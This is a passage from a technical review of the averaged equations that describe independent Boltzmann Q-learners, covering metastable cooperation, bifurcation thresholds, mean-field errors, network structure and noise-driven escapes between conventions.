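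As α goes to zero, the real agents follow the frequency-aware equations, so Gaisbauer and colleagues' claim that the basins of the two-dimensional system become exact in this limit is wrong for the equations they use. Their simulations started at Q₂ = −0.25, where both versions of the equations give the same outcome, so they could not have revealed the error.

Their proof that differences within a group shrink exponentially also leaves out the factor p. Suppose two members of a group value speaking at 0 and −0.3, and speaking brings an average reward of 0.5. At β = 10, the first member speaks half the time, and its value rises at 0.25 per unit of rescaled time. The second speaks 5% of the time, and its value rises at only 0.04, so the gap between them grows before it shrinks.

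### Two million rounds of cooperation

The frequency factors have their strongest effects when the agents also discount the future. Goll and colleagues show this with two learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The temperature is T = 1 (β = 1) and the learning rate is α = 0.01.

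If the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating yields 3x on average and defecting yields 1 + 4x. Defecting is better by 1 + x, so the symmetric fixed point satisfies x = 1/(1 + exp(1 + x)), which gives x ≈ 0.227. The equal-rate equation converges to this point within a few hundred steps, whatever the discount factor.

Real Q-learners with γ = 0.8 behave quite differently. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, entered a metastable phase after a few hundred steps, left it after about 70,000, and then oscillated until the simulation ended. In another run, they started at 0.9 and 0.7 and appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. They then entered the same metastable phase as in the first run, followed by the same oscillation.

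The agents cooperated for a long time because they rarely tried defecting, which would have given a higher return. When both cooperate, each gets 3 per round, and with γ = 0.8 the value of cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. An agent that defected would get 5 plus the discounted value 0.8 × 15, or 17. Learning this takes many defections, because each one moves the agent's estimate of defection's value only a hundredth of the way to its target.

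To estimate how long the agents take to find this out, suppose both start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, with values of 1.1 for cooperating and −1.1 for defecting. In the first few hundred rounds the value of cooperating rises quickly, and defection becomes so rare that its value stops near −0.7. The difference between the two values then grows to 15.7, at which an agent defects about once in e^15.7, or 6.6 million, rounds. Each defection raises the value of defecting by 0.01 × 17.7 ≈ 0.18 and makes the next about 19% more likely. Adding up the shrinking waits between defections gives roughly 4 × 10⁷ rounds before cooperation collapses. This supports the preprint's figure caption, which gives 4 × 10⁷ steps to reach the fixed point from this start, over its text, which gives four billion.

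The wait falls exponentially with the level at which the neglected value gets stuck, by a factor of nearly three for each unit. An agent that starts at 0.7 defects more often in the early rounds, so its value of defecting rises further before defection becomes rare. This is why the run from 0.9 and 0.7 left cooperation so much sooner.

Discounting magnifies the values by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it does not change which option is better at the fixed point, or by how much. Because the values are larger, a neglected option can fall much further behind. At γ = 0, the reward for mutual cooperation is worth 3, and all paths in the simulations eventually came close to the fixed point. At γ = 0.97 it is worth 100, and Goll and colleagues find that cooperation from a start at 0.9 lasts longer than any feasible simulation.

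They also tried high initial values, centred on 25, which is the level no value can stay above in the long run when γ = 0.8, since 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25. The metastable cooperation did not occur. Agents who overrate both options keep returning to the one they have neglected, as in the third row of the stag hunt table.

The run that started near one half got stuck in an asymmetric phase. Both agents soon learned that defection was more rewarding, and agent 2's cooperation happened to fall slightly faster. Because agent 2 nearly always defects, agent 1's values approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so agent 1 cooperates 27% of the time. Against agent 1, agent 2's values should be about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, which would make it cooperate about 22% of the time. But agent 2 hardly ever cooperates, so it rarely updates its value for cooperating, which stays far too low.

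Once that value has caught up, agent 2 starts to cooperate, which raises agent 1's reward for both actions. Agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its value of defecting rises first, and its cooperation drops almost to zero. Agent 2 now earns less from defecting. It updates its value of defecting often, so that value falls quickly and agent 2 cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the same process repeats faster.

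### Where the oscillation begins

A short calculation shows at which γ the fixed point becomes unstable. Let player 1's values for cooperating and defecting deviate from the fixed point by small amounts u and v, and player 2's by −u and −v. With T = 1, player 1's cooperation probability rises by s(u − v), where s = x(1 − x) ≈ 0.175, and player 2's falls by the same amount. That lowers player 1's reward for cooperating by 3s(u − v) and its reward for defecting by 4s(u − v). Near the fixed point the larger value is the one for defecting, so the discount term adds γv to both. In rescaled time,

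du/dτ = x[−3s(u − v) + γv − u]

dv/dτ = (1 − x)[−4s(u − v) + γv − v]

The determinant of this system is x(1 − x)(1 − γ)(1 − s), which is positive for every γ below 1. Stability therefore depends on the trace:

−x(1 + 3s) + (1 − x)(γ − 1 + 4s)

With x ≈ 0.227, this is about 0.773γ − 0.577, which is zero at γ ≈ 0.75. Goll and colleagues found the same threshold from the eigenvalues of the full system of four values. They call the change a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which is the equivalent for maps of a Hopf bifurcation. Near the threshold, small oscillations have a period of about 33 units of rescaled time, or 3,300 rounds at α = 0.01.

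Without the factors x and 1 − x, the trace is γ − 2 + s, which is always negative because γ is below 1 and s is at most 0.25. This agrees with Kianercy and Galstyan's proof that the equal-rate equations for two players with two options have no limit cycles. The difference comes from the terms 3s and 4s. A partner who cooperates more raises the rewards for both actions by almost the same amount. When both values adjust at the same speed, these effects nearly cancel, leaving only s. Real learners defect more than three times as often as they cooperate, so the value of defecting adjusts first.

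If both players deviate in the same direction instead, the terms with s change sign. The trace is then negative for every γ below 1, and these deviations die out. So in the equations, two players who start with identical values converge to the fixed point even at γ = 0.8. Random choices soon make real players' values differ, and deviations in opposite directions can then grow.

The formula also holds at other temperatures if s = x(1 − x)/T, where x is the fixed point at that temperature. At T = 0.3, the players cooperate about 3% of the time at the fixed point, and the threshold falls to γ ≈ 0.64. At T = 10, they cooperate 46% of the time, the two speeds are almost equal, and no γ below 1 makes the fixed point unstable.

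The instability can also occur without discounting. With γ = 0, suppose both rewards a player can get from a cooperating partner rise by 7, so that each player gets 10 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 12. The advantage of defecting is still 1 + x, so the equal-rate equation for Δ and its fixed point do not change. In the frequency-aware equation, however, the trace rises from −0.58 to +0.09 and the fixed point becomes unstable. An increase of about 6 is enough to reach the stability threshold. Goll and colleagues note that similar phenomena can occur without discounting when several agents contribute to a public good, another case where one agent's cooperation helps others whatever they do.

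The work has since appeared in a journal as *Explaining Metastable Cooperation in Independent Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Barfuss and Heitzig, 2026), which retains the metastable cooperation and the bifurcation as main results. Goll's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), reports the same phenomena in learners that remember the previous round.

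### Agents that fit the simpler equation

One can also keep the equal-rate equation and change the agents. Goll and colleagues trace the idea to Leslie and Collins, who used it in 2005. Kaisers and Tuyls turned it into a separate algorithm in 2010, called frequency-adjusted Q-learning, after they had noticed that ordinary Q-learners departed from the predictions. The algorithm makes larger corrections to options that the agent chooses less often:

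Q_a ← Q_a + α·min(b/p_a, 1)·(r + γM − Q_a)

The constant b lies between 0 and 1. If p_a is at least b, the agent updates option a with probability p_a and multiplies the correction by b/p_a. The p_a cancels, so the value of any such option moves at an average rate of αb. This is the equal-rate equation with a smaller learning rate.

The minimum keeps the effective learning rate from exceeding α, but an option with a probability below b still learns at speed αp_a. With b = 0.1, an option that the agent chooses 1% of the time learns ten times more slowly than options it chooses at least 10% of the time. A smaller b equalizes speeds over a wider range of probabilities but slows learning overall. Rarely chosen options also get a few large corrections instead of many small ones, which makes their values noisier.

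In the prisoner's dilemma above, b = 0.1 would be enough to prevent the long cooperation. Two agents who start at 90% cooperation defect in 10% of the rounds, which is just often enough for the values of both options to update at the same speed. The value of cooperating then starts losing its lead immediately, and the averaged path falls to 23% cooperation in several thousand rounds. Neither option's probability drops below 0.1 along the way.

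Large batches equalise the speeds in another way, because each update corrects the value of every option that the agent chose at least once in the K rounds of the batch. The agent misses option a in the whole batch with probability (1 − p_a)^K. Per update, the value of that option therefore moves at an average speed of

α[1 − (1 − p_a)^K]

The speed is αp_a for K = 1, as in ordinary Q-learning, and α for every option when the batch is infinite. The table gives the speed as a fraction of α.

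| Probability of the option | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

A batch has to be several times larger than 1/p_a before the option's value updates about as fast as the other's. This may partly explain why Barfuss needed batches of about a thousand rounds or more for reliable agreement with the deterministic equations. At the high inverse temperatures in his tests, even a modest difference in value means the lower-valued option is chosen very rarely. A smaller learning rate also reduces noise, but unlike a large batch, it cannot make the values update at the same speed, because it slows both by the same factor.

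Hu and colleagues name the same two cases, frequency adjustment and many interactions per update, as the ones where the replicator form is accurate. Whether either remedy is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone using learning agents to compute an equilibrium can choose whichever algorithm converges. In a model of people or animals, the slow learning about neglected options may be part of the behaviour under study, in which case removing it would be a mistake.

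### When unused options fade

Some models of learning use a rule that looks similar but gives the frequency factor a permanent effect. All values decay by a fraction φ in each round, and the agent then adds the reward to the value of the chosen option:

Q_a ← (1 − φ)Q_a + r if the agent chose a

Q_a ← (1 − φ)Q_a otherwise

Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, writes the rule in this form. The values are now fading totals of past rewards instead of estimates of the reward per try. Averaging gives

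dQ_A/dt = p·r_A − φQ_A

dQ_B/dt = (1 − p)r_B − φQ_B

In Q-learning, the choice probability p multiplies the whole gap between reward and value, so it drops out at a fixed point, where the gap is zero. Here p multiplies only the reward, so the fixed point is Q_A = p·r_A/φ, and an option has a high value partly because the agent chooses it often.

Suppose both options pay the same amount π. Subtracting the equations gives

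dΔ/dt = π(2p − 1) − φΔ = π·tanh(βΔ/2) − φΔ

This equation closes in Δ, and apart from the constants it is the equation of the coordination game. At Δ = 0 its slope is πβ/2 − φ, so indifference becomes unstable when

β > 2φ/π

Above this threshold, the agent develops a lasting preference for one of two identical options. The agent coordinates with its own past choices, so this can happen without another agent. The earlier table for the coordination game applies with βπ/φ in place of β. With φ = 0.05 and π = 1, the threshold is β = 0.1, and at β = 0.15 the agent chooses the option it prefers 93% of the time.

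A Q-learner with two equally good options has no such preference in the long run. Both of its values approach π, and Δ = 0 is the only fixed point at every β. It can still avoid one option for a very long time if that option's value starts too low, so over a short period it may look the same as an agent with fading totals. The two behave differently after being forced to use the neglected option for a while. The Q-learner's value for that option rises towards π, and the avoidance ends permanently. The agent with fading totals returns to the option it preferred before, unless the interruption lasts long enough to reverse the sign of Δ, in which case its preference switches to the other option.

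In *Market Organisation and Trading Relationships*, Weisbuch, Kirman and Herreiner (2000) used such learners to explain buyers' habits in a market for perishable goods where sellers post no prices. Buyers learn from the profits they have made with each seller. In the model, some buyers become loyal to particular sellers while others keep shopping around, with a sharp division between the two groups. This pattern is consistent with data from the Marseille fish market.

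The threshold in the fish-market model agrees with the calculation above. According to the *Conclusions* of the online version, stable trading relationships appear when β divided by the number of shops exceeds the reciprocal of the discounted sum of profits. A profit of π per visit that fades at a rate φ adds up to π/φ, so the condition for n shops is β/n > φ/π. For two shops, this is β > 2φ/π.

The equations give the same threshold for n shops. When a buyer visits all n shops equally often, a small shift in values towards some shops changes the visiting probabilities by β/n times as much. The shift grows at a rate of πβ/n − φ, which is positive when βπ/φ exceeds n. With three or more shops, however, loyalty can persist below this threshold. For three shops, indifference becomes unstable at βπ/φ = 3, but a buyer who already strongly favours one shop can remain loyal down to about 2.75. The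 change from shopping around to loyalty is therefore sudden, whereas with two equal shops it is continuous, though steep at first.

These thresholds are sharp only in the averaged equations. *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets* (2015) studies traders who choose between markets and, when β is high, split into groups that prefer different markets. At any positive learning rate this transition is smooth, and it becomes sharper as the learning rate falls.

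Fading totals can also preserve a choice that is plainly worse. In the bargaining game that Weisbuch studies, two agents each demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each receives its demand if the two add up to at most 100%, and nothing otherwise. At β = 2 and φ = 0.05, one stable state has everyone demanding 30%. The value of this demand is 0.3/0.05 = 6, and the values of the others are close to zero. An agent that tried 50% would get it, but a single success would raise the value of that demand by only 0.5, leaving it far below 6. Under Q-learning at the same β, this state could be at most metastable, not a fixed point, because the values would approach the actual rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and the agents would demand more.

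In this game, the averaged equations that include the choice probabilities closely predicted the main transition. They place it at β ≈ 0.57, and in the simulations agents who started with demands of 30% or 70% switched to 50% when β fell to 0.571. At β = 2, however, Weisbuch found many more lasting states in the simulations than in the equations, with different shares of the population settled on different demands.

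## Replacing many agents by one average agent

The averaged equations for Weisbuch's bargaining game have a stable state in which every agent switches between high and low demands. At β = 2 and φ = 0.05, solving them gives an agent who demands 70% of the pie in 82% of rounds, 30% in 15% and half in the rest. In Weisbuch's simulations, each agent instead comes to strongly prefer one demand, and the population divides into agents who ask for 70% and agents who ask for 30%. The equations cannot show this division because they describe a single agent who plays against copies of itself.

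### Averaging the opponents and averaging the values

The mean-field approximation usually combines two replacements. The first replaces the opponents an agent actually meets with an average opponent, who chooses A with the population's average probability. The second computes that probability by applying the softmax rule to the population's average value difference. Gaisbauer and colleagues state that they take this second step, inserting each group's average value instead of averaging the members' probabilities of speaking.

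Replacing an agent's possible opponents with one average opponent leaves the expected reward unchanged when agents play in pairs and draw their opponents at random. Suppose a stag hunter is equally likely to meet an agent who hunts the stag 90% of the time and one who does so 50% of the time. The expected rewards are 3.7 and 2.5, which average 3.1, the same as against an opponent who hunts the stag 70% of the time. This holds because the expected reward is a linear function of the opponent's probability of hunting the stag. *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019) derives this step from a Taylor expansion and neglects the higher-order terms, which are exactly zero for such games. Rewards still vary with which opponent is drawn, and that variation is part of the noise. The replacement is less safe when the reward jumps at a threshold,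 as at a bar that people enjoy only when it is less than 60% full. Attendance fluctuates around its average, so the expected reward differs from the reward at average attendance.

The second replacement introduces an error even in an infinite population, because the softmax rule is curved. Write Δ̄ for the average value difference and Var(Δ) for its variance across agents. A Taylor expansion gives

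mean of p(Δ) ≈ p(Δ̄) + ½ p″(Δ̄) Var(Δ)

where p″, the curvature of the softmax rule, is β²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The curvature is negative when p is above one half and positive when it is below, so differences between agents push the average choice towards one half. They have much the same effect as a lower β. The error is never larger than 0.048β² times the variance, which is 0.43 times the variance at β = 3 and 4.8 times at β = 10.

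An error of this size can change which choice is more rewarding, as one population in the 2022 study by Hu and colleagues shows. Its agents choose between a Mac and a Windows computer at β = 3. Their starting values average −0.5 for the Mac and 0 for Windows, and the value differences have a standard deviation of about 0.39. An agent with the average values would choose the Mac 18% of the time, but the actual agents choose it 23% of the time on average. In the first ten rounds, the Mac is more rewarding if more than 20% of the population choose it, so the average-agent approximation gives Windows as the more rewarding choice when it is actually the Mac.

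Persistent differences between agents also change where bifurcations occur. If the agents' value differences in the coordination game keep a standard deviation of 0.2 around their mean, an undecided population becomes unstable at β ≈ 2.08 instead of 2.

### When agents grow alike

The closure error disappears if the agents become identical, so the approximation depends on whether their differences shrink. Gaisbauer and colleagues argue that they do within each opinion group. All members of group 1 face the same penalty for speaking and meet the same mixture of people from group 2. Their expected rewards differ only because no agent meets itself. The member with the highest value is the most inclined to speak, so the other members it meets speak slightly less, on average, than the group as a whole. The member with the lowest value meets members who speak slightly more than the group average.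 The highest member therefore expects no more reward than the lowest, and the gap between their values shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τ).

For any two members i and j of group 1, the equal-rate equations give

d(Q_i − Q_j)/dτ = −(Q_i − Q_j) − [h₁/(N₁ − 1)](p_i − p_j)

The second term arises because an agent never meets itself. Members of a group approve of each other, so this term has the same sign as the first and speeds up convergence. In a group of 100 it is tiny, which leaves the first term. That term would be there in any game, because two agents who expect the same reward both move towards it, and so towards each other. The approval that the proof relies on therefore matters only in small groups.

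The argument covers only expected changes when values update at equal speeds. Random rewards keep creating new differences between agents, and agents who update only the option they chose can drift apart for a while, as the previous section showed. But once the average rewards settle in a large, well-mixed population of Q-learners, every agent's values move toward the same two numbers, although the value of a rarely chosen option may move slowly.

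### When agents take opposite roles

In a small population, the second term can reverse the result. Suppose each of N agents meets another agent at random in every round and plays either the coordination game or an anti-coordination game, which pays 1 for choosing different options and 0 otherwise.

At Δ = 0, a small increase in another agent's Δ raises that agent's probability of choosing A by β/4 times the increase. That agent is one of N − 1 possible partners, so the average partner's probability rises by 1/(N − 1) of that amount, and the reward difference changes by twice the rise in the average. The Jacobian of the N-agent equal-rate equations therefore has −1 on the diagonal and ±β/(2(N − 1)) everywhere else, with plus for coordination and minus for anti-coordination.

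Such a matrix has only two distinct eigenvalues, one for disturbances that shift all agents equally and one for disturbances that make the agents differ without changing their average.

| Game | All agents move together | Agents move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | −1 + β/2 | −1 − β/(2(N − 1)) |
| Anti-coordination | −1 − β/2 | −1 + β/(2(N − 1)) |

In the coordination game, differences between agents always die out, and the equation for one average agent gives the correct threshold, β = 2. In the anti-coordination game, the average agent's equation has the eigenvalue −1 − β/2 and predicts that random choice is stable at every β, but the real agents leave that state once β exceeds 2(N − 1).

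For two agents, the threshold is β = 2. At β = 3, one agent settles into choosing A 93% of the time and the other 7% of the time, so they choose different options in 87% of rounds, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Their values still average to Δ = 0, as the one-agent equation predicts. A plot of only the population averages would therefore show no error, even though the equation mispredicts both agents' behavior and the rewards they earn.

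The threshold rises quickly with population size, to 18 for ten agents and 198 for a hundred. An agent who leans towards A makes B slightly more rewarding for everyone else, but in a large group this effect is too weak to sustain a division of roles. Dividing roles also brings less benefit in a larger group, because an agent in a perfectly divided population meets someone with the opposite choice with probability N/(2(N − 1)), which is 1 for two agents, 0.56 for ten and 0.505 for a hundred.

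### An equation for the whole distribution

If agents start out different, one can give up the second replacement and keep the first. Imagine each agent as a dot on a map whose coordinates are its two values, Q_A and Q_B. Let f be the density of dots at each place. The density in a small area changes only because dots move in or out, which gives

∂f/∂t = −∂(f·v_A)/∂Q_A − ∂(f·v_B)/∂Q_B

v_A = αp(r_A − Q_A), v_B = α(1 − p)(r_B − Q_B)

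The velocities v_A and v_B are given by the two frequency-aware equations. The probability p is calculated from the values at each place on the map, so agents with different values learn at different speeds. The rewards r_A and r_B depend on the average of p over all the dots. The equation for the dots is a continuity equation, the kind physicists use for the flow of a fluid. If all agents start with identical values, the dots form a single point that never spreads, and the continuity equation reduces to the two frequency-aware equations.

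Hu, Leung and Leung derived this system for repeated games and compared it with simulations of 1,000 agents at α = 0.1 and β = 2. In each round, an agent played either 50 random opponents or all 999 and learned from its average payoff. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, a stag hunt and a hawk-dove game, in which each player does best by being aggressive if the other is not. In all four, the average values over 100 runs closely matched the predictions. Three further starting distributions in the stag hunt led to different paths, which the equation also reproduced.

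These tests suit a theory without noise because averaging over 50 opponents removes most of the randomness from each reward. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Leung and colleagues (2022) add a term for the randomness that remains when agents meet few others and have incomplete information. They find that a population under these conditions can reach a qualitatively different outcome than it would if every agent interacted with all the others and had complete information.

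The 2022 study by Hu and colleagues extends the equation to any game in which an agent's reward depends on its own choice and the share of the population choosing each option. The study includes two cases where the replicator form of the equal-rate equation fails for mixed populations. The first is the choice between Mac and Windows described above. After ten rounds, the rewards change so that the Mac is better only if more than half the population chooses it. The replicator equation predicts that everyone quickly moves to the Mac, but the population moved to Windows in all 100 simulated runs.

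In the second case, the rewards stay fixed, the Mac needs 20% of the population to be the better choice, and about 25% choose it at the start. The replicator equation predicts that the Mac's share will rise immediately. In the simulations, the share fell for about 50 rounds before it rose, and the continuity equation reproduced the fall. The share probably fell because most agents were using Windows and so learned its reward sooner than the Mac's slightly higher one. Lowering β, which makes agents try both more evenly, removed the fall. These cases do not show how much of the replicator equation's failure comes from ignoring the spread of values and how much from assuming equal speeds.

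According to Hu and colleagues, the continuity equation works well for populations of at least several hundred agents with smoothly distributed values, but may be inaccurate for populations of a few dozen. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version that also covers other learning rules, such as Cross learning. This version requires all agents to use the same rule with the same settings, and any two agents with the same values to expect the same reward. The second condition fails when agents keep the same neighbours.

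### Traders who divide between markets

Unlike Q-learners, agents whose value estimates fade for actions they don't take can have two stable preferences under identical conditions, as the fish-market buyers did. A large population of such agents can split permanently, or nearly permanently, into groups with different preferences, even if all the agents start the same.

In *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets*, Alorić, Sollich and colleagues study this with traders who choose each round whether to buy or sell and at which of two markets. One market's prices favour buyers and the other's favour sellers. After each round, a trader moves the value of the chosen action towards the profit earned and all other values towards zero. With α = 0.1 and β = 3.45, the traders form one group with weak preferences. At β = 7.14, they split into four groups, one for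 each combination of market and role.

Two of the groups trade at the market where the price favours them, which earns them more per trade but often leaves them without a partner. The other two accept worse prices and trade more often. If everyone insisted on good prices, all the buyers would be at one market and all the sellers at the other, and nobody could trade. The average trader of this population has no preference between the markets, so an equation for that trader would leave out the loyalty that allows trade at both. The divided population also earns more on average than an undivided one would at the same β.

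To find the threshold, Alorić and colleagues calculate the chances of trading in an undivided population, hold them fixed, and check whether a single trader facing those chances has more than one stable fixed point. For small α, a second stable fixed point appears at β ≈ 5.9. In a simpler version, where each trader buys with a fixed probability and chooses only the market, it appears at β ≈ 3.55. For the simpler version they also calculate the whole distribution of Δ, including the spread due to random profits. This distribution agrees well with simulations of only 200 traders at α = 0.1, on both sides of the threshold.

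They look for the division in the values rather than the choice probabilities because, at a high β, the softmax rule turns moderate differences in value into probabilities near 0 or 1. A single broad group of traders can then look like two groups on a plot of probabilities. This effect is connected with the closure error.

The groups are also not permanent at a positive learning rate. Traders occasionally switch groups, so they all earn the same over a very long time, but the time this takes appears to grow exponentially with 1/α.

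Many assignments of traders to roles produce the same numbers of buyers and sellers, so a market's totals do not determine what each trader does. *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using Experience Weighted Attraction Learning* (Nicole and Sollich, 2017) shows that the Nash equilibria do not determine this either, but that the learning process selects among them. In some of the selected states, groups of traders use different strategies, and the members of at least one group still mix their actions. *Fragmentation in trader preferences among multiple markets* (2020) considers more than two markets and finds that loyal groups form over a wider range of settings when the markets are similar, so large differences between markets do not explain the division.

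### Agents with fixed neighbours

Everything so far has assumed that agents meet new partners all the time. If they keep the same ones, a small amount of influence can travel back and forth between two neighbours and build up. The Jacobian shows how much this changes the anti-coordination game. On a network where everyone has k neighbours and receives the average reward from them, its eigenvalues at Δ = 0 are

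λ = −1 − βμ/(2k)

where μ runs through the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. Differences between agents grow once β exceeds 2k/|μ_min|, where μ_min is the most negative of these.

If everyone is connected to everyone, μ_min is −1 and the threshold is 2(N − 1), as before. On a ring with an even number of agents, or on a square grid that alternates like a chessboard, μ_min is −k and the threshold is β = 2 for any number of agents, because each agent can take the opposite role from all its neighbours. On a large random network with four neighbours each, μ_min is close to −2√3 and the threshold is about 2.3. A hundred agents would therefore need β = 198 to divide in a mixed population, but can divide at a β just above 2 if they have fixed neighbours. The one-agent equation is the same in both cases and shows no instability.

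Coordination changes too. In the equations for a ring of 100 agents, one half of the ring can start to lean towards A and the other towards B at β ≈ 2.004, only slightly above the value at which a common convention starts to grow. This calculation does not show how long such a pattern lasts. Weisbuch mentions simulations by Poza and colleagues of a related bargaining game on a square grid, in which different areas sometimes settled on different norms.

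Fixed neighbours also make values correlated when no pattern grows. Suppose two agents play the coordination game only with each other at β below 2, and both values update at equal speed. Random rewards disturb the two agents independently. In the equations, shared movements decay at a rate of 1 − β/2 and opposite movements at 1 + β/2, so the shared ones last longer. For small α, the correlation between the two agents' Δ is therefore β/2. At β = 1 this is 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for 100 well-mixed agents. A smaller learning rate makes the fluctuations smaller but leaves the correlation unchanged.

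A common remedy is pair approximation, which tracks how often linked agents make each combination of choices. In the stag hunt, let x be the share of agents hunting the stag and y the probability that a stag hunter's neighbour also hunts it. The mean-field approximation assumes y = x. With x = 0.5, stag hunting brings 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from hunting hares. If stag hunters cluster so that y = 0.7, stag hunting brings 3.1 on average and is the better choice. To get a closed set of equations, pair approximation assumes that an agent's neighbours choose independently given the agent's own choice.

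*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) applies the method to Q-learners on a square grid, whose rewards also depend on their neighbours' reputations. It tracks pairs of cooperators, pairs of defectors and mixed pairs, and justifies the approximation by a small learning rate, α = 0.1, at which values change slowly compared with the pattern of choices. This justification is incomplete for learners with stored values. Two neighbours choose separately in each round, so any correlation between their choices comes from their values. Slowly changing values can still be strongly correlated, as in the two-agent example, and the choices alone do not show how far apart the values are.

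Outside value learning, *q-deformed evolutionary dynamics in simple matrix games* (2024) finds that pair approximation matches simulations well on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours. In one case on other networks, the approximation predicts the right final state but underestimates how fast the system approaches it, especially when agents have few neighbours.

Chu and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*, use the combinations of choices that an agent's neighbours can make to derive an equation for the distribution of Q-values. They report that the equation describes simulated learning exactly on several types of regular graph. Liu, Jiang and colleagues extend the approach to other graphs in *A formal model for multiagent Q-learning on graphs*, and *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent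 Stochastic Games* applies pair approximation to games whose states change.

### A test on four kinds of network

Wang and colleagues explicitly make the mean-field assumption that an agent's neighbours choose independently of one another, each with the population's average probabilities. Because an agent's reward is the average payoff from its neighbours, its expected reward then does not depend on how many neighbours it has. The equation is therefore the same for a sparse network as for a mixed population.

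They also assume, in their equation for the distribution of values, that every agent updates an option at a speed set by the population's average choice, not by its own. Hu, Leung and Leung do not need this assumption. At β = 2, an agent with Δ = −1 chooses A only 12% of the time. If the population chooses A half the time, the equation updates that agent's value of A about four times as fast as the agent's own choices would. The equation therefore captures only part of the slow learning about neglected options, even though it keeps the whole distribution.

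In the model, a shared resource grows when enough agents cooperate and shrinks otherwise, and its level changes the rewards. Wang and colleagues simulated up to four types of network in which agents had an average of 4, 10 or 16 neighbours, typically at α = 0.4 and β = 2. The approximation's typical error in the share of cooperation and in the resource level, both on a scale from 0 to 1, was of the order of 0.01. The error generally fell with larger populations and more neighbours per agent. The fit was visibly worse on networks that link agents close together in space, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

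These comparisons used a version in which a richer resource makes defection more attractive. That feedback counteracts deviations, which helps an approximate equation stay close to the simulation. Wang and colleagues also study the opposite version, in which a richer resource rewards cooperation and the starting point determines whether the population ends in abundance or depletion. A small error near the boundary between those two outcomes could change the result, but for that version they show only paths from the mean-field equation, not simulations.

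## Noise that the equations leave out

Under an averaged equation, a population that has settled near a stable fixed point stays there. Real agents can leave, even after a long time, because an unlikely run of rewards can carry their values across the boundary between two outcomes. The time before they leave can be a few thousand rounds or longer than any simulation, depending on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of agents.

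### The order of the two limits

The theorem behind the averaged equation shows that, over a fixed length of rescaled time, the equation becomes accurate as α goes to zero, with a typical error of order √α. If α is fixed instead and the agents learn forever, they eventually leave any stable fixed point that noise can push them out of. If they can also return, the long-run outcome no longer depends on the starting values, only on how long the agents stay near each fixed point before leaving.

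The two results are consistent because the typical time before an escape grows exponentially with 1/α. For a small enough α, it exceeds any time fixed in advance. The equation can be trusted for periods much shorter than the escape time, which is hard to estimate.

A sudden change after a long quiet phase can occur without noise. The cooperation that Goll and colleagues studied ends after millions of rounds even in a noise-free model. Changing the learning rate α helps to distinguish slow learning from a noise-driven escape. When α is halved, a phase that ends through slow learning lasts roughly twice as long, whereas the exponent of an escape time doubles, so a wait of a thousand rounds can become a million.

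### A barrier between two conventions

In the coordination game at β = 3, the reduced equation has two stable conventions, at Δ ≈ 0.86 and Δ ≈ −0.86, and an unstable fixed point at zero. Suppose N agents form new random pairs in every round and each agent updates both values from its partner's choice, as the equal-rate equation assumes. A partner who chooses A moves the agent's Δ towards 1, and one who chooses B moves it towards −1. At α = 0.1, six rounds in which every partner happened to choose B would move the whole population from 0.86 to just below zero.

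Let σ² be the variance of one agent's reward difference in one round. The agents' random deviations are independent, so they partly cancel in the population average Δ̄, which follows approximately

dΔ̄ = [tanh(3Δ̄/2) − Δ̄] dτ + √(ασ²/N) dW

The first term of this stochastic differential equation is the drift, which is the same as in the averaged equation. In the second term, dW is a normally distributed random step with mean zero and variance dτ, independent of all earlier steps.

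The drift is the downhill slope of a potential, a landscape in which the population moves like a ball in thick oil:

U(Δ) = Δ²/2 − (2/3) ln cosh(3Δ/2)

The potential is 0 at Δ = 0 and about −0.077 at each convention, so a barrier of height 0.077 separates the two valleys. For weak noise, a formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the average time to cross into the other valley. In rescaled time, it is

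11 × exp(2 × 0.077 × N/(ασ²))

The factor 11 is 2π/√(0.61 × 0.5), where 0.61 and 0.5 are the magnitudes of the drift's slope at the convention and at the top of the barrier. The variance σ² is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 at the top of the barrier. With σ² set to 1 everywhere, two values of α/N give very different results.

| α/N | Example | Exponent | Escape time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 agents, α = 0.1 | 3.1 | about 2,500 |
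| 0.01 | 10 agents, α = 0.1 | 15.4 | about 500 million |

Two agents therefore switch conventions many times in a long simulation, but ten agents will almost certainly keep the first convention they reach. For a hundred agents at the same α, the exponent is 154 and escape is practically impossible.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates for the equal-rate rule. For long waits even the order of magnitude is doubtful, because the exponent contains the barrier multiplied by N/α, which magnifies any error in the barrier. The noise is also not constant. Near a convention most partners choose the same option, so σ² is only about 0.26 there and escape is harder than the table indicates. Using the actual distribution of rewards along the whole path, and assuming that all agents move together, raises the exponent from 0.154N/α to about 0.22N/α. Ten agents would then keep a convention roughly a thousand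 times longer. Ordinary Q-learners have two values that change at varying speeds, so no single potential describes them.

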